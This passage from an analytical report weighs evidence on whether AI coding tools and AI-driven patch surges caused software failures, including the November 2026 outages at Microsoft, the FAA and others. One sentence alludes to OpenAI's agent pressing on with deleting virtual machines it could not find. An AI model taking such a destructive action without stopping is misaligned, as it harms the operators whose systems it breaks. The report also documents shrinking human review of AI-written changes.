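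He and colleagues measured quality by counting reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, so by this measure the average change got no worse. But reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. Across the whole company, pull requests more than tripled and the revert share fell only slightly, so the total number of reverts must have grown considerably. This roughly matches the second row of the table above.

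Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, more than any other kind of change, while new features grew by a factor of 2.1. The company may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker. They found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but it misses bugs that were fixed later, in another repository or by another developer.

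In the study, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the target was announced in June 2025, but this doesn't show that AI-written code is safer. The figure measures how often a pull request was itself a revert, not how often one was later reverted. Engineers rarely need AI to write a revert because GitHub can generate one at the press of a button.

### What reverts miss

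A revert is only one way to repair a bad change. When the shop's billing job fails because the `tax_code` column is gone, the finance team may edit its script to work without it, or an engineer may write a new migration that adds it back. Neither counts as a revert. Teams also switch off faulty features with a setting or fix them in the next release. The revert count also gives a misspelled label the same weight as a twelve-hour outage.

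He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the cost of maintaining the code. They reasonably interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a slow decline could still be under way.

Someone also has to notice a bad change before it can be reverted, and people at this company were reviewing changes less closely. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

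Public repositories show some of the same decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI. Pull requests with detectable AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on these pull requests as reviewers had written in early 2024. Comments also fell on pull requests with no detectable AI use, to 46% of the early 2024 level.

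The company in He and colleagues' study is also close to a best case, because it paid for unlimited AI use and had many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, which probably have more undocumented dependencies, the estimated increase in output from AI was about 12% and not statistically significant. The study therefore provides the least evidence about systems where side effects are hardest to foresee.

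### More commits in each release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once interactive agents were added, and by 180% with autonomous agents.

Releases to users grew much less than coding did. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to steps that still depend on people, such as review, where they estimate that AI is a poor substitute for human effort.

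The study measured output, not failures, but its figures suggest how risk could change. With 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, an average release contains about 2.2 times as many commits. If each commit is as risky as before, each release is roughly twice as likely to break something, and whoever investigates has about twice as many commits to check. But some of the extra commits may never ship, and a slow human step gives people time to catch mistakes.

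Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. A failure in an app that hardly anyone uses adds to the count of failures but does almost no harm.

### What surveys of engineers can show

Surveys can cover failures that did not lead to a revert. Google's DORA research program, for example, asks teams about delivery instability, roughly how often a deployment fails or needs unplanned repair work. According to a caution from He and colleagues, such measures are based on the assumption that humans write the code. Survey results also depend on what respondents remember and what they count as a failure.

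Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of those leaders, 81% said their organization had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and 79% said releases come no faster than before AI.

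These are opinions, and the sponsor benefits if companies worry about bugs. Even if every answer were accurate, we could infer little about risk from the 81%. Suppose each company released 1,000 AI-written changes in those six months and one in 600 caused an incident. Then 81% of the companies would have had at least one incident. One in 600 is far lower than the rate at the regulated company described earlier, where 2.4% of changes caused a serious incident. A large company that uses AI for most of its code will almost certainly have some incident linked to AI, however good the code is.

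### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organizations had outages within a week, and many people blamed AI. The table combines the operators' explanations with figures from *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) and other press reports.

| Date | Operator | What happened | Operator's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other services failed for almost 24 hours, and 450 million people use the email service | A hidden defect in Windows that appeared under load |
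| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No flights could depart for almost five hours, and airlines canceled more than 12,000 | A badly installed router on a faulty line |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers had trouble with online accounts and payments | A software bug in a hardware system on its own premises |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Some of the pilots' applications failed for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights | A technology problem |
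| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network failed | Reduced service during routine maintenance |

Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay also went down that week. No operator reported an attack.

AI could have contributed to an outage in two ways. It could have written the change that broke something, as discussed in the earlier sections. Or it could have found so many security flaws that people hurried to install fixes, in which case people may have written and approved every faulty change. The outage could also have had nothing to do with AI and merely coincided with its widespread use. News coverage often failed to distinguish these possibilities. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, suggests that AI wrote the faulty changes, but the article describes a rush to fix flaws that AI had found. Amazon's earlier dispute over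 "GenAI-assisted" changes involved a similar ambiguity.

### What the later investigations found

Two of the operators have since published detailed explanations, and neither explanation depends on AI.

In its final report, released on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blamed a defect in the gateway servers that handle email connections, in a configuration that standard Windows installations don't use. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the system would normally have coped with all three together. But with the defect, servers stopped responding, and the extra traffic then spread to the others in a cascade like those described earlier.

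Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports Microsoft's preliminary account that an update in July had introduced the defect, maintenance had cut gateway capacity by 14%, and more than 80% of the affected servers became unresponsive. A person, an AI tool or both might have written the July update. Either way, its author would have had to foresee a combination of loads that arose about four months later.

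The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, explained the ground stop to Congress on 1 December. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians first tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They tried again on 13 November. The router again had trouble joining the network because of a flaw in the fiber optic line, but a technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of messages that made radar and radio unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic.

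The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, instead blames two incompatible types of router and says that moving a circuit from copper to fiber made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The two accounts are reasonably consistent, though in each one the other party is more to blame.

Bedford said he was surprised that one device in a remote place could have such an effect. The technician may not have foreseen it either, but the failed first attempt was a good reason to stop. OpenAI's agent also had good reason to stop when it could not find the virtual machines it was supposed to delete. L3Harris says it has completed thousands of similar upgrades without disrupting air traffic. That is a very low failure rate per change, but one failure still grounded flights across the country. The FAA has since suspended the installations and disabled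 68 routers already in place, according to *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* (Moon, 2026).

### Did AI push people to patch too fast?

The evidence that hurried patching has caused outages comes mainly from reports about the NSA and the banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Forlini adds that teams are racing to install patches because AI is finding flaws so quickly. Three unnamed people familiar with private talks had already told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had said much the same to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, notes that The Next Web had not verified the Sun's report.

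Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and probably hears things the public doesn't, so the claim deserves some weight. But Warner's own statement was more careful. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that Warner called the assessment preliminary, named no affected systems and established no common cause.

The operators' explanations neither confirm nor contradict the claim. Organizations often install patches during routine maintenance, so the NSA's account is compatible with a botched patch. Chase's software bug could have arrived with a patch the same day or gone unnoticed for years. Sources also differ on how many banks had outages. Forlini lists Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) report in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that Bank of America's and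 Citigroup's own services were working, and that their customers had trouble only when dealing with Chase.

The pressure to patch, at least, is well documented. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Stanciuc. Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports more than 1,200 for November, nearly 20 times the number a year earlier. Bank of America told investors in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

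Rushing can increase both the number of changes and the risk of each one. If an organization installs eight times as many fixes and skips enough testing to make each one twice as risky, it should expect 16 times as many failures. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without the full testing cycle. Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That reviewer is in the same position as the developer who approves the migration at the shop.

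Leaving flaws unpatched is also risky. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies work through the flaws. Some of the hurry may be unnecessary, since attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%, of the roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Companies could rush the patches for those flaws and test the rest properly, though nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use next, and attackers have AI tools too.

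Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, which sells observability tools, rejects the link to AI. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Fong-Jones says the outages have "very little" in common and calls them cascading failures, which have happened for decades. The later findings on Microsoft and the FAA support this view. It explains the NSA and Chase outages less well, because a cascade accounts for how a small fault grows but not for why somebody made the change that started it.

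Officials, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, have said both that the outages are unrelated and that a surge of patches is behind some of them. These statements can both be true. If many organizations hurry at once, their failures become more frequent without sharing a technical cause, much as an icy morning causes many unrelated car accidents.

### A record week and a quiet month

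Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days ending on 16 November. Walker reports that this was the highest weekly total in a year. But Downdetector counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five.

The two figures measure different things. There were fewer major outages than normal, but those that happened affected an unusually large number of people. The number of reports also depends on publicity and on who uses the service. Outlook's users can file millions of reports, while NSA staff are unlikely to use a public website to report an outage on a classified network.

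A cluster of outages in one week is not very surprising either. If major outages happen independently at a rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more. So neither one bad week nor one quiet month is good evidence of whether reliability has changed.

### Which data would settle the question?

No public evidence shows that AI wrote the change behind any of the November outages, and only the NSA and Chase outages have a reported link to hurried patches. Each operator could resolve these questions for its own outage by publishing which change started it, who or what wrote that change, and why the team made it when it did.

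The general question needs records of ordinary changes as well as failures.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Are AI-written changes riskier? | The author, size, service and reviews of every change, and any incident traced to it |
| Does hurry make changes riskier? | When somebody found the flaw and whether AI was involved, when the fix went live, and which tests the team skipped |
| Are services less reliable? | Minutes of failure and number of users affected, for the same services over several years |

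A count of AI-linked failures is misleading without a comparison between the failure rates of AI-written and human-written changes of similar difficulty. If AI writes 90% of a company's changes, about 90% of the failures will involve an AI-written change even if those changes are just as likely to fail as human-written ones. Even if the rates are equal, AI could still have affected reliability, because the company would have made fewer changes without it.

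Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a person or an AI wrote a change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period, even at organizations that develop AI. Many developers probably use AI without leaving a trace. A comparison of AI-written and human-written changes would then count some AI-written changes as human-written, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

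Serious failures are rare, so a comparison also needs a lot of data. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 86,000 changes of each kind to distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.6%, but only about 4,700 to distinguish 0.5% from 1%. He and colleagues' 196,212 pull requests would have been enough for either comparison if AI had written half of them and the company had linked each one to the incidents it caused. Meta already links changes to incidents to train its risk score, so the cost of collecting the data is probably not the main obstacle at a large company.

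The effect of rushing fixes would be easier to measure. A company with hundreds of non-urgent fixes waiting could choose half of them at random for immediate release and fully test the others first. The difference in failures between the two groups would show how many failures rushing causes, and the company could weigh that against the risk of leaving the flaws unfixed for a few more days.
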